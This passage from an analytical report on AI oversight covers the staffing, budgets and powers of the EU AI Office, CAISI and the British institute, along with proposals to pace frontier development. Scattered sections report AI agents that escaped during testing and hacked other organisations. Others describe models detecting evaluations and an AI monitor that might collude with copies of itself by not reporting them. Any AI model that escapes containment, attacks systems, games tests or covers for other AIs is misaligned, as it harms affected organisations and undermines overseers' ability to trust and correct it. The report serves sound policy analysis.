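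The 71 people work in two of those six units. One checks how the most advanced models handle risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, and the other deals with regulation and compliance, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. If the first has about 37 people, the second has about 34. The slight fall from "over 40" may mean some people left, or that Virkkunen counted some whom others did not. The October figure for the whole office, from The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*, is also lower, and it isn't clear why.

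The office is growing, though perhaps later than some headlines suggested. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) described an expansion of 38 people as enforcement started. Politis reported that the Commission had advertised contract posts and expected about 40 to become available in the two units during 2027. These may well be the same posts, in which case few of the new staff were at work in August.

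### Pricing CAISI's tasks

Few people have estimated how large these bodies should be. The most detailed attempt is by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, which estimated the cost of the work the Trump administration has given CAISI.

CAISI has roughly one employee for each task the government has given it, though some of the tasks overlap. Mahmood's summary of the White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan lists fifteen tasks for CAISI, and the Commerce Secretary had announced six the month before. They include testing whether models could help someone make biological weapons, looking for hidden backdoors in Chinese models and writing standards for secure data centres.

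IFP's calculation works as follows:

1. A technical employee earns $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale. Multiplying by 1.8 to include benefits and NIST's running costs gives about $350,000 a year.
2. IFP estimated how many people each group of tasks needs, after speaking to staff at leading testing organisations and looking at bodies such as the British institute.
3. It added leadership and support staff, at about one for every six to ten technical staff.
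4. It added 10 per cent for other overheads.
5. To the new total it added 10 per cent for contracts and grants, and 8 per cent for computing.

A limited CAISI would cost $26 million a year, and a full one up to $84 million. The limited version would run basic tests on new American and foreign models and write some baseline standards, but leave out many secondary tasks. The full version would test more models more often and could do everything in the Action Plan on preparing for advanced AI. It would also help the intelligence agencies decide what to find out about foreign AI projects.

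These figures imply a headcount of about 185, although this is an inference and not IFP's own number. After steps 4 and 5, each employee costs $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18, or about $454,000, and the headcount is $84 million divided by that cost. As a check, CAISI's current $15 million would pay for 33 people, not far from the 20 to 30 it employs.

Estimating staff from the tasks gives a slightly smaller number. IFP prices its four groups of tasks at $3.5 million for bringing experts into government, $24.6 million for developing tests and standards, $13.7 million for monitoring AI and running the tests, and $10.2 million for sharing the results and working with industry and other countries. If those sums are all for staff, the total of $52 million pays for 149 people. Adding support staff at IFP's ratios brings the total to between 163 and 173 people, at a cost of $74 million to $79 million. IFP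 presumably allowed for more managers and support staff than its ratios suggest. By either estimate, a full CAISI would be six or seven times its present size.

The same cost per employee shows what other proposals would buy.

| Proposal | Money a year | Implied staff |
|---|---|---|
| Funds in hand in 2026 | $15 million | 33 |
| House bill to give CAISI a basis in law | $20 million | 44 |
| IFP's limited version | $26 million | 57 |
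| President's request for fiscal 2027 | $27 million | 59 |
| IFP's full version | $84 million | 185 |
| Draft Great American AI Act | $100 million | 220 |

The sponsor of the House bill, Jay Obernolte, thinks CAISI needs about $100 million. He proposed that amount in committee but withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say exactly what CAISI would need, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. A House rule also stopped the committee from going above $20 million, Transformer reported. Mahmood suggests $50 million to $100 million, so people with different politics have arrived at similar figures. However, they don't seem to have used independent methods, and only IFP shows its arithmetic in any detail.

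IFP's estimate is probably too low in places. The full version would have less than $6 million a year for computing, which isn't much for a body that has to test agents on long tasks. IFP also expects tests to last many years before they need major updates, which seems optimistic because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. IFP points out that a flat salary understates the cost of senior researchers, though it overstates the cost of administrators.

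A bigger limitation is that IFP's $84 million estimate is for a body that tests, advises and writes standards. A regulator would also need lawyers, inspectors and people to decide on licences, so $84 million would not pay for an AI equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

IFP also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of its government budget to this as Britain does. That looks too high, because the British state spends roughly £1.3 trillion a year and the US federal government roughly $7 trillion, so the same share would be nearer $350 million. The comparison isn't very useful anyway, because testing a model costs about as much in a small country as in a large one.

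### The estimate for Europe

Pour Demain, a European think tank, has recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models in the EU. Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, reports that the think tank found the AI Office's projected staff and budget inadequate for the enforcement work ahead, but does not explain how the think tank reached 160.

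Christoph gives his own reasons for thinking the office is too small. The Commission team that enforces the Digital Services Act, an EU law on online platforms, had more people and could draw on years of experience with competition cases. Few outside experts are qualified to evaluate frontier models for the office. Its responsibilities are also growing, because recent changes to the AI Act put it in charge of AI products whose maker also built the underlying model, and of AI built into the largest platforms and search engines. These are good reasons to expect the office to need more people, but they don't explain why it should have 160 rather than 100 or 300.

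According to the Swedish Dagens PS article *EU blir världens AI-polis*, supervising the most powerful models will probably take more than 150 people. This may be Pour Demain's figure, rounded, so it is weak confirmation. If the Commission fills all 40 posts in 2027, its two enforcement units will have about 111 people, roughly 70 per cent of the number Pour Demain wants.

### A tester without influence

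More staff would not have given CAISI much say in the American government's most forceful actions on AI in 2026.

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order calling for a voluntary framework under which the government would get access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order ruled out any licensing requirement. It told the Treasury Department, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to develop a classified way of measuring models' hacking ability. Those agencies, not CAISI, would also decide which models were advanced enough for the framework to cover, according to a letter from the Office of Senator Budd (2026).

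Ten days later, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, argued that, regardless of what the order said, this was licensing in practice.

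CAISI is part of the department that blocked Anthropic's models, and its staff seem to have tested one of them only days earlier. But Transformer reports that the decision resulted from a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders, and that CAISI's evaluations had little effect on it. CAISI had expertise and at least some access, but nobody in the government or the companies had a legal duty to act on its findings.

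In the same month, the administration told CAISI to stop publishing its evaluations. CAISI had published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, as recently as May. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, asked the White House to let it publish again, because companies and outside researchers use its findings to improve their work and avoid unsafe models. The Associated Press reported in November that CAISI still wasn't publishing. By then the administration was also refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the other agencies have enough people for the job.

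CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April the White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started. Axios reported in *Scoop* that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned after three months, though a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary. The head of NIST has been acting director since then.

More recently, the administration asked CAISI officials to report informally to a White House office, two former officials told the Associated Press. Critics worry that the White House might soften findings that embarrass the industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money and prominence. There is little sign of added prominence so far. In October, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal AI policy, with leaders from the intelligence agencies, the Federal Trade Commission,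 the Pentagon and the federal personnel office, according to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*. None of the four leaders named in the article comes from CAISI.

The House bill would put CAISI into law, which should make it harder for a president to abolish or redirect the center. The bill also calls for a study of whether CAISI belongs in NIST. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, which exists to promote economic growth and so has a milder form of the conflict of interest that led Congress to break up the Atomic Energy Commission. Some lawmakers have discussed the Departments of Energy, State or War as alternatives. The Department of War is a major customer for AI, so moving CAISI there could replace one conflict of interest with another.

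### What the EU has done with its powers

The EU's AI Office can start by demanding documents from an AI company. If those aren't enough, or if its panel of independent experts warns of a serious risk, it can demand access to the company's model and evaluate it. It can then order the company to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, to withdraw the model from the European market.

The highest fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is larger. For Google's parent company, Alphabet, that would be more than €9 billion. Christoph gives a lower maximum of 1 per cent for companies that refuse to provide information or access, but this appears to be a mistake, because Article 101 of the AI Act and Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* both apply the 3 per cent limit to those cases too.

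The office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. About ten companies with the most advanced models got questions about safety, and about twenty got questions about copyright and training data, according to Virkkunen's account in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. The first group included at least one of OpenAI and Anthropic, and some requests went to Chinese companies. The safety questions covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the way their models are used. The office also sent guidance on how outside evaluations should work.

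Mätzler, whose firm represents AI companies in their dealings with the AI Office, writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the firm had found the office very cooperative before August. The new requests, by contrast, assume that companies have already prepared their documents and worked out which rules apply to them.

Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a Euronews report that the Commission is also investigating OpenAI and Anthropic because their agents hacked into other organisations over the summer. Both companies had volunteered documents, but the office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests for more. Neither the British institute nor CAISI would have had the legal power to require more.

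The AI Act may not cover these incidents. The agents escaped during testing, and some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption puts testing out of the office's reach. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* agreed that the rules don't apply during testing, but argued that they apply once a model escapes and affects the EU market. On that reading, the office could act against a company after an escape, but would have much less power to prevent one. It can still ask companies how they contain their models, as it did in August.

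Legal power did not guarantee access either. It took the EU months to test Mythos because of the American export controls, The New Indian Express reported, and an EU official admitted that this could happen again. The EU can keep a model off its market until the developer cooperates. This protects European customers, but the office still doesn't learn what the model can do, and someone elsewhere could still use it to attack a European hospital. The Commission is also building its own secure facilities for testing frontier models, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), but these will help only if it can get the models.

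Before enforcement began, researchers and campaign groups urged the Commission in a letter to use its powers early. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups behind the letter, said that the first three to six months would probably "set the tone for years", according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission also faces pressure from President Trump, who accused the EU of "robbing" American companies after it announced an €890 million fine for Google in July.

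It is too early to call the office timid. It sent about thirty requests in the first month, a fairly quick start compared with the Commission's enforcement of the Digital Services Act, which produced cases within months but no fines in the first year. The effect of the office's size may be clearer in what it neglects. It has 71 people, so every investigation of an escaped agent leaves fewer to look at other harms. Laura Lazaro Cabrera of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, warned in Dagens PS that the office could focus entirely on cybersecurity and loss of control because those make the headlines.

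### Is a smaller body enough?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission requested 2,606 full-time-equivalent staff for fiscal 2027, about thirteen times the number of people doing this work at the three AI bodies. The comparison is only rough, partly because nuclear inspectors have to look at pumps and valves at 54 plants, whereas a government can learn something about every copy of a model from one test. The nuclear figure also includes staff who license new reactors and write rules, while much of the British institute's work is research. The three AI bodies often test the same models, so adding up their staff exaggerates how much gets checked.

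The gap looks much smaller when counted by company. If Pour Demain's 160 people supervised the ten or so companies that received safety questions, each company would have about 16 supervisors, compared with about 23 regulators for each American nuclear plant. But nobody has shown that an AI company needs as much supervision as a nuclear plant, so the similarity doesn't support Pour Demain's estimate.

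The case for a small body is strongest when its main job is to warn the government. Mahmood wants CAISI to act as a "technical strike team" that lends its experts to other agencies, and argues that a few informed analysts could have predicted AI's huge demand for electricity years in advance. METR's assessment of Anthropic is better evidence, because it took little more than half a person-year of work and uncovered things that public data didn't show. Ten such reviews a year would take about six people, if the companies cooperated.

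A small body can also rely on others' work. IFP assigns few staff to general capability tests because the industry already does these well, and it expects the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security to help with chemical and biological tests. If companies have to hire outside auditors, the government could concentrate on checking the auditors. But a similar arrangement failed at Boeing, where the FAA had too few people overseeing the Boeing employees it had delegated work to.

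Supervision is harder for a small team because it involves several tasks at once. Since August, the AI Office has had to handle requests to about thirty companies, investigate two of them and work on its own testing facilities. Brando Benifei, who helped lead the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, considers its staffing nowhere near enough. A few dozen experts can probably give a government good warning about new models, but supervising the companies continuously probably takes closer to Pour Demain's 160, and perhaps more if the same body also has to inspect and license them.

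### International proposals

The delay over Mythos showed how much one government's overseer can depend on another government. On 23 November 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI's risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*).

Finland and Norway had already proposed an international body to monitor AI safety. Twenty other countries signed their initiative and the EU has backed it, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026). The US administration opposes international regulation, arguing that it would hold back innovation. Virkkunen has promised to keep seeking an agreement and said that talks were also under way in the G7.

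A more modest effort already exists. Britain, Japan, South Korea, the United States and the EU, among others, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members are developing common ways to test models and record the results, which could save them from repeating one another's work. CAISI and the British institute have also agreed to share research and testing.

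A new monitoring body would have little to monitor without the United States and China, where most frontier developers are. The International Atomic Energy Agency has existed since 1957 and still can't review the safety of a nuclear plant without an invitation. Governments that want to protect their AI companies' secrets are unlikely to accept stricter terms at first.

An AI treaty could begin instead with governments reviewing one another's reports, as they do under the nuclear safety convention. That takes few people, since the Nuclear Regulatory Commission assigns only about four to such work. But each government would need an overseer that was free to share what it finds, and in June the US administration told CAISI to stop publishing its findings.

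## Can the institutions be built in time?

Governments could probably set up the missing AI oversight bodies within a year or two of deciding to. Staffing them with experienced people could take closer to a decade at the rate the field has been growing, and AI companies release stronger models every few months. The three main ways to narrow the gap are to hire faster, have AI do some of the checking, or slow AI development down.

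### Decades and weeks

The starting points in the table are the first full-scale American nuclear power plant, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, and the first scheduled passenger airline, which flew across Tampa Bay, Florida.

| | Nuclear power | Aviation |
|---|---|---|
| First regular use | 1957 | 1914 |
| Separate regulator | 1974, after 17 years | 1958, after 44 years |
| Independent accident investigator | No permanent one | 1974, after 60 years |
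| Industry peer review | 1979, after 22 years | Late 1990s, after more than 80 years |

The last aviation entry, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team, is only a rough equivalent of the nuclear industry's INPO because it studies accidents but doesn't inspect its members. The federal government regulated both industries in the meantime. Congress passed the first federal law on air safety in 1926, and the Atomic Energy Commission licensed reactors from the start.

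Most of those years passed before anybody decided to act. American power companies founded INPO nine months after Three Mile Island, and the Navy created SUBSAFE less than two months after losing the Thresher. A government that wanted a new body could therefore have one much sooner.

Measured in years, institutions to oversee AI have developed faster than those in either industry. Britain set up its institute within about a year of ChatGPT's launch on 30 November 2022, and the EU's AI Office gained the power to fine companies less than four years after the launch.

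But AI is also changing much faster than nuclear power did. The reactors that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over in the 1970s worked on the same principles as Shippingport, so an inspector's experience stayed useful for decades. If an AI company replaced its best model every four months, it would go through about fifty models in the seventeen years that nuclear power took to get a separate regulator. In July 2026 Micah Carroll, who works on misalignment at OpenAI, wrote that "every couple of weeks" new models would significantly raise the stakes of misuse and misalignment. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Amodei has compared political institutions to Treebeard, the slow-speaking walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings*.

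### Where would the people come from?

In a 2025 survey, Stephen McAleese found about 1,100 full-time equivalents working on AI safety worldwide, with about 600 in technical work and 500 in governance, policy and advocacy. McAleese listed the organisations he could find and estimated each one's staff from its website, its publications and LinkedIn.

The total is probably too low. Readers pointed out that many academics and company researchers do safety work without belonging to a safety organisation. The survey also listed 75 people at Britain's AI Security Institute, which had about 250. Some errors went the other way, including one organisation that was counted twice. One reader noticed that McAleese's estimates for past years had risen sharply since his previous survey, and suggested that the current ones might need to rise by 50 to 100 per cent. Even if the true number were double the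 survey's total, the whole field would be smaller than the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and most people in the field do research or advocacy and have no experience of inspection.

McAleese's figures suggest that technical staff had been increasing by about 21 per cent a year and the others by about 30 per cent. At 25 per cent a year, the time the workforce takes to grow tenfold is

**ln 10 ÷ ln 1.25 ≈ 10.3 years**

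so 1,100 people in 2025 would become 11,000 around the start of 2036. At 50 per cent a year it would take 5.7 years. Even a workforce that doubled every year would need 3.3 years, long enough for ten new models at one every four months.

AI safety has plenty of beginners but too few people who can supervise them. Its training fellowships expected to produce 2,000 to 2,500 graduates in 2026, about twice the number of people McAleese found in the whole field, and many accept fewer than 3 per cent of applicants. In late 2025 MATS Research, which runs one of these fellowships, interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. It found that organisations with money to hire often couldn't, because each senior researcher can mentor only a few juniors before the quality of the work drops. These organisations took only people who needed almost no supervision, and relied heavily on recommendations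 from colleagues they trusted. These findings are impressions from a small number of interviews, mostly about technical research.

Suppose each experienced researcher trains two newcomers at a time, and a newcomer needs four years before training others. If nobody leaves, the number of experienced researchers triples every four years, which is about 32 per cent growth a year. A bigger budget wouldn't change that rate unless it shortened the training or let each experienced researcher take more trainees.

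The institutions could recruit people with experience in other fields. A bank auditor could check whether an AI company keeps its monitoring records, and someone who has run a hospital's emergency planning could rehearse a shutdown. Neither would need to know how to train a model. The hardest people to find are those who can judge whether a model's test results are meaningful, and most of them work for AI companies.

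Public bodies struggle to compete for technical staff. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported in autumn 2025 that the office was advertising salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, lightly taxed, while technical staff at leading AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million. Hiring took several months, and some candidates accepted other jobs while they waited. The office still hadn't filled the post of lead scientific adviser, though applications had closed the previous December.

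The AI Office can hire only EU citizens. It also faces pressure to balance its hiring across the 27 nationalities, although András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, thought this was an unspoken political wish and not a formal rule. Siddhi Pal of the think tank Interface said that Europe had few AI experts, and that many of them moved to the United States or preferred cities such as London and Paris to Brussels.

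Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, has argued that the office's safety and compliance units need at least 200 people. They had 71 in August 2026. If they grew by a quarter each year, they would reach 200 in spring 2031. The roughly 40 posts planned for 2027 would make growth much faster at first, if the office can fill them.

### Building like a start-up

Britain avoided several of these problems. Transformer reported that its AI Security Institute had grown to about 250 people, around 90 of them technical, within two years of its launch in 2023. The institute could pay more than the civil service normally does and hire people of almost any nationality for many technical jobs. It also began with £100 million, more than double the AI Office's €46.5 million. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said that the government had freed it from much of the usual bureaucracy so that it could work like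 a start-up.

Other governments could copy most of those choices. Congress has given the Nuclear Regulatory Commission similar freedom over hiring and pay, but the commission barely used it, so legal changes also need managers who are ready to act on them.

One limit of the British approach is that the institute does research and has no power over companies. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute suggested that this might partly explain the British institute's speed. An agency that can fine a company €15 million needs lawyers, appeal procedures and rules on conflicts of interest, and improvising those would be unwise.

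An institute that hires quickly from a small pool also leaves fewer people for everyone else. At least two people moved from the AI Office to the British institute in 2025, which left the total number of overseers unchanged. The institute has also added to that total by recruiting senior people from Google DeepMind and OpenAI. But its early pace of hiring may not have lasted. By late 2026 it described its technical staff only as "more than 100", compared with about 90 a year earlier.

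### Using AI to check AI

AI is the only kind of overseer that can expand as quickly as the systems it oversees, and the amount of work makes using it tempting. Anthropic recently found and fixed more than 18,000 internal security problems, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Reviewing those fixes at an hour each would take one person working full time about ten years.

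AI helps most with work that is slow to do but quick to check. If a model finds a possible hole in a company's security, an engineer can run the attack and see whether it works. If the model finds nothing, it is much harder to check that there are no holes.

| Task for an AI overseer | If it reports a problem | If it reports none |
|---|---|---|
| Find security holes in a company's code | Run the attack | It may have missed some |
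| Find agents' jobs with no monitoring record | Look up the job | Count the jobs from billing data and compare |
| Read agents' activity for signs of sabotage | A person reads the suspicious passage | Nobody can confirm it without rereading everything |
| Look for hazards that a safety case left out | A specialist considers the hazard | The specialist knows little more than before |

A company's agents might produce a million activity records a day, of which 100 show something harmful. If a person needs ten minutes to read one record, reading them all would take nearly 21,000 people working eight-hour days. An AI reviewer that catches 95 of the harmful records and wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless ones would pass on about 1,100 records a day, which 23 people could read.

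This is a large saving, but five harmful records remain among the almost one million that the reviewer passed. Someone who read a thousand of those at random would have about a 1 in 200 chance of finding a harmful one. The company can estimate how many harmful records its reviewer misses only by planting some itself, and planted sabotage may be easier to spot than real sabotage.

The five misses would matter more if they weren't random. A reviewer built on the same model as the agents may have picked up the same faults in training, an example of common-cause failure. It might accept the agents' excuses, or even deliberately fail to report a copy of itself. A rival company's model would be more independent, though it was probably trained on much of the same text, and the company running the agents would have to show its records to a competitor's system. Redwood Research's work on control often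 uses an older, weaker model as the monitor because it is less likely to be capable of plotting, though it is also easier to fool.

AI doesn't remove the shortage of experienced people. Interviewees told MATS Research that senior engineers notice when AI-written code is badly designed, while juniors often accept it uncritically. They also expected to need fewer juniors for technical work within two to five years. That would save money at first, but future senior staff can only come from today's juniors, so an overseer should keep training them even when a model could do their work for less.

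### The case for slowing down

On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI development. They wrote that companies and countries were under too much competitive pressure to slow down alone. Signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. According to CNA's *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*, OpenAI responded that AI development might one day accelerate so much that the world would need to control its pace.

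The open letter from frontier lab employees did not yet ask anyone to slow down. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, thought this explained its wide support, since people could sign it without agreeing on how dangerous AI was or when to act. It also meant a company could endorse the letter without changing anything.

Amodei went further in September in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He argued that slowing down would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He thought an extra year or two would now let them greatly reduce the risk. He was worried by how much AI was speeding up its own development and by the break-in at Hugging Face. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable but equally misaligned group of agents could take over the entire internet.

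On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law with five parts. It would apply only to frontier companies, and Diario TI gives the details:

- Companies would assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies or licensed testers would test models, and regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use.
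- Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, as some bank supervisors do.
- A company would wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build the next ones. A qualified agency could extend the wait, and safety work would be exempt.
- Companies couldn't train or deploy models beyond certain levels of ability unless their safeguards had improved to match.

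Amodei didn't suggest figures for those levels, which he would leave to a body such as CAISI.

Anthropic is trying a weaker version on itself. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reported that Anthropic's waiting period will be 14 days, though it may get longer. The company has also delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, and is moving more than another 100 technical staff into safety and security work. Amodei describes these steps as experiments, so Anthropic could drop them.

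The proposed 75-day wait would do little to help institutions grow. If companies produce a much stronger model every six months, and the wait delays each successor by the full 75 days, four generations would take 34 months instead of 24. In those ten extra months, a workforce growing by a quarter each year would expand by about 20 per cent. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep working with older models while they waited.

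The wait would be more useful for checking each model. METR's investigation of Anthropic took eleven weeks, which would fit within a 90-day wait but not a 14-day one. A small team of evaluators could finish a serious review before the new model started speeding up development of the next one, if the team already existed when the wait began.

### Who gains from a slower race?

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", arguing that big companies can absorb the fixed costs of compliance and start-ups can't. The objection has some force, since Anthropic would help shape the rules for its own market. But the plan exempts smaller companies, and the waiting period would hold back the leaders while everyone behind them caught up. Sacks's point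 applies better to a company just about to reach the frontier, which would suddenly need auditors, evaluators and risk reports. Exempting small companies also creates a risk, because people can download some smaller models and remove their safeguards.

President Trump objects that China could catch up if American rules are strict. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Amodei responds by proposing to block exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China, cut off Chinese access to data centres abroad, and protect American models from theft and copying. If this works, American companies could slow down without losing their lead.

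It would also make an agreement with China harder to reach, and coordination with authoritarian governments is part of Amodei's own plan. According to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, China's leader, Xi Jinping, dismissed the September essay as a "Cold War playbook". If China believes a slowdown is meant to keep it behind, it has little reason to join. Still, the two governments have agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which would be useful even if they never agree on pace.

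Other critics think the plan is too weak. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control". A ban would give institutions far more time than a 90-day wait, but somebody would still have to decide which models were too powerful and find any that companies trained in secret. Those jobs need expert staff and access to computing records, as Amodei's plan does.

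In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz supports most of the five parts but doubts that they would constrain companies much. The leading companies already test their models and allow outside testing, and a company could write a risk report that met the rules but revealed little. He also reports that companies have not given embedded evaluators all the access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

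That last problem could undermine the waiting period. A company might announce that it was waiting while its engineers quietly used the new model to help build the next one, and an outsider could tell only from internal records of who had used the model and for what. VandeHei and Allen noted that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay, Congress had passed no new law. To enforce a wait of any length, Congress would first have to give some overseer a right to those records.
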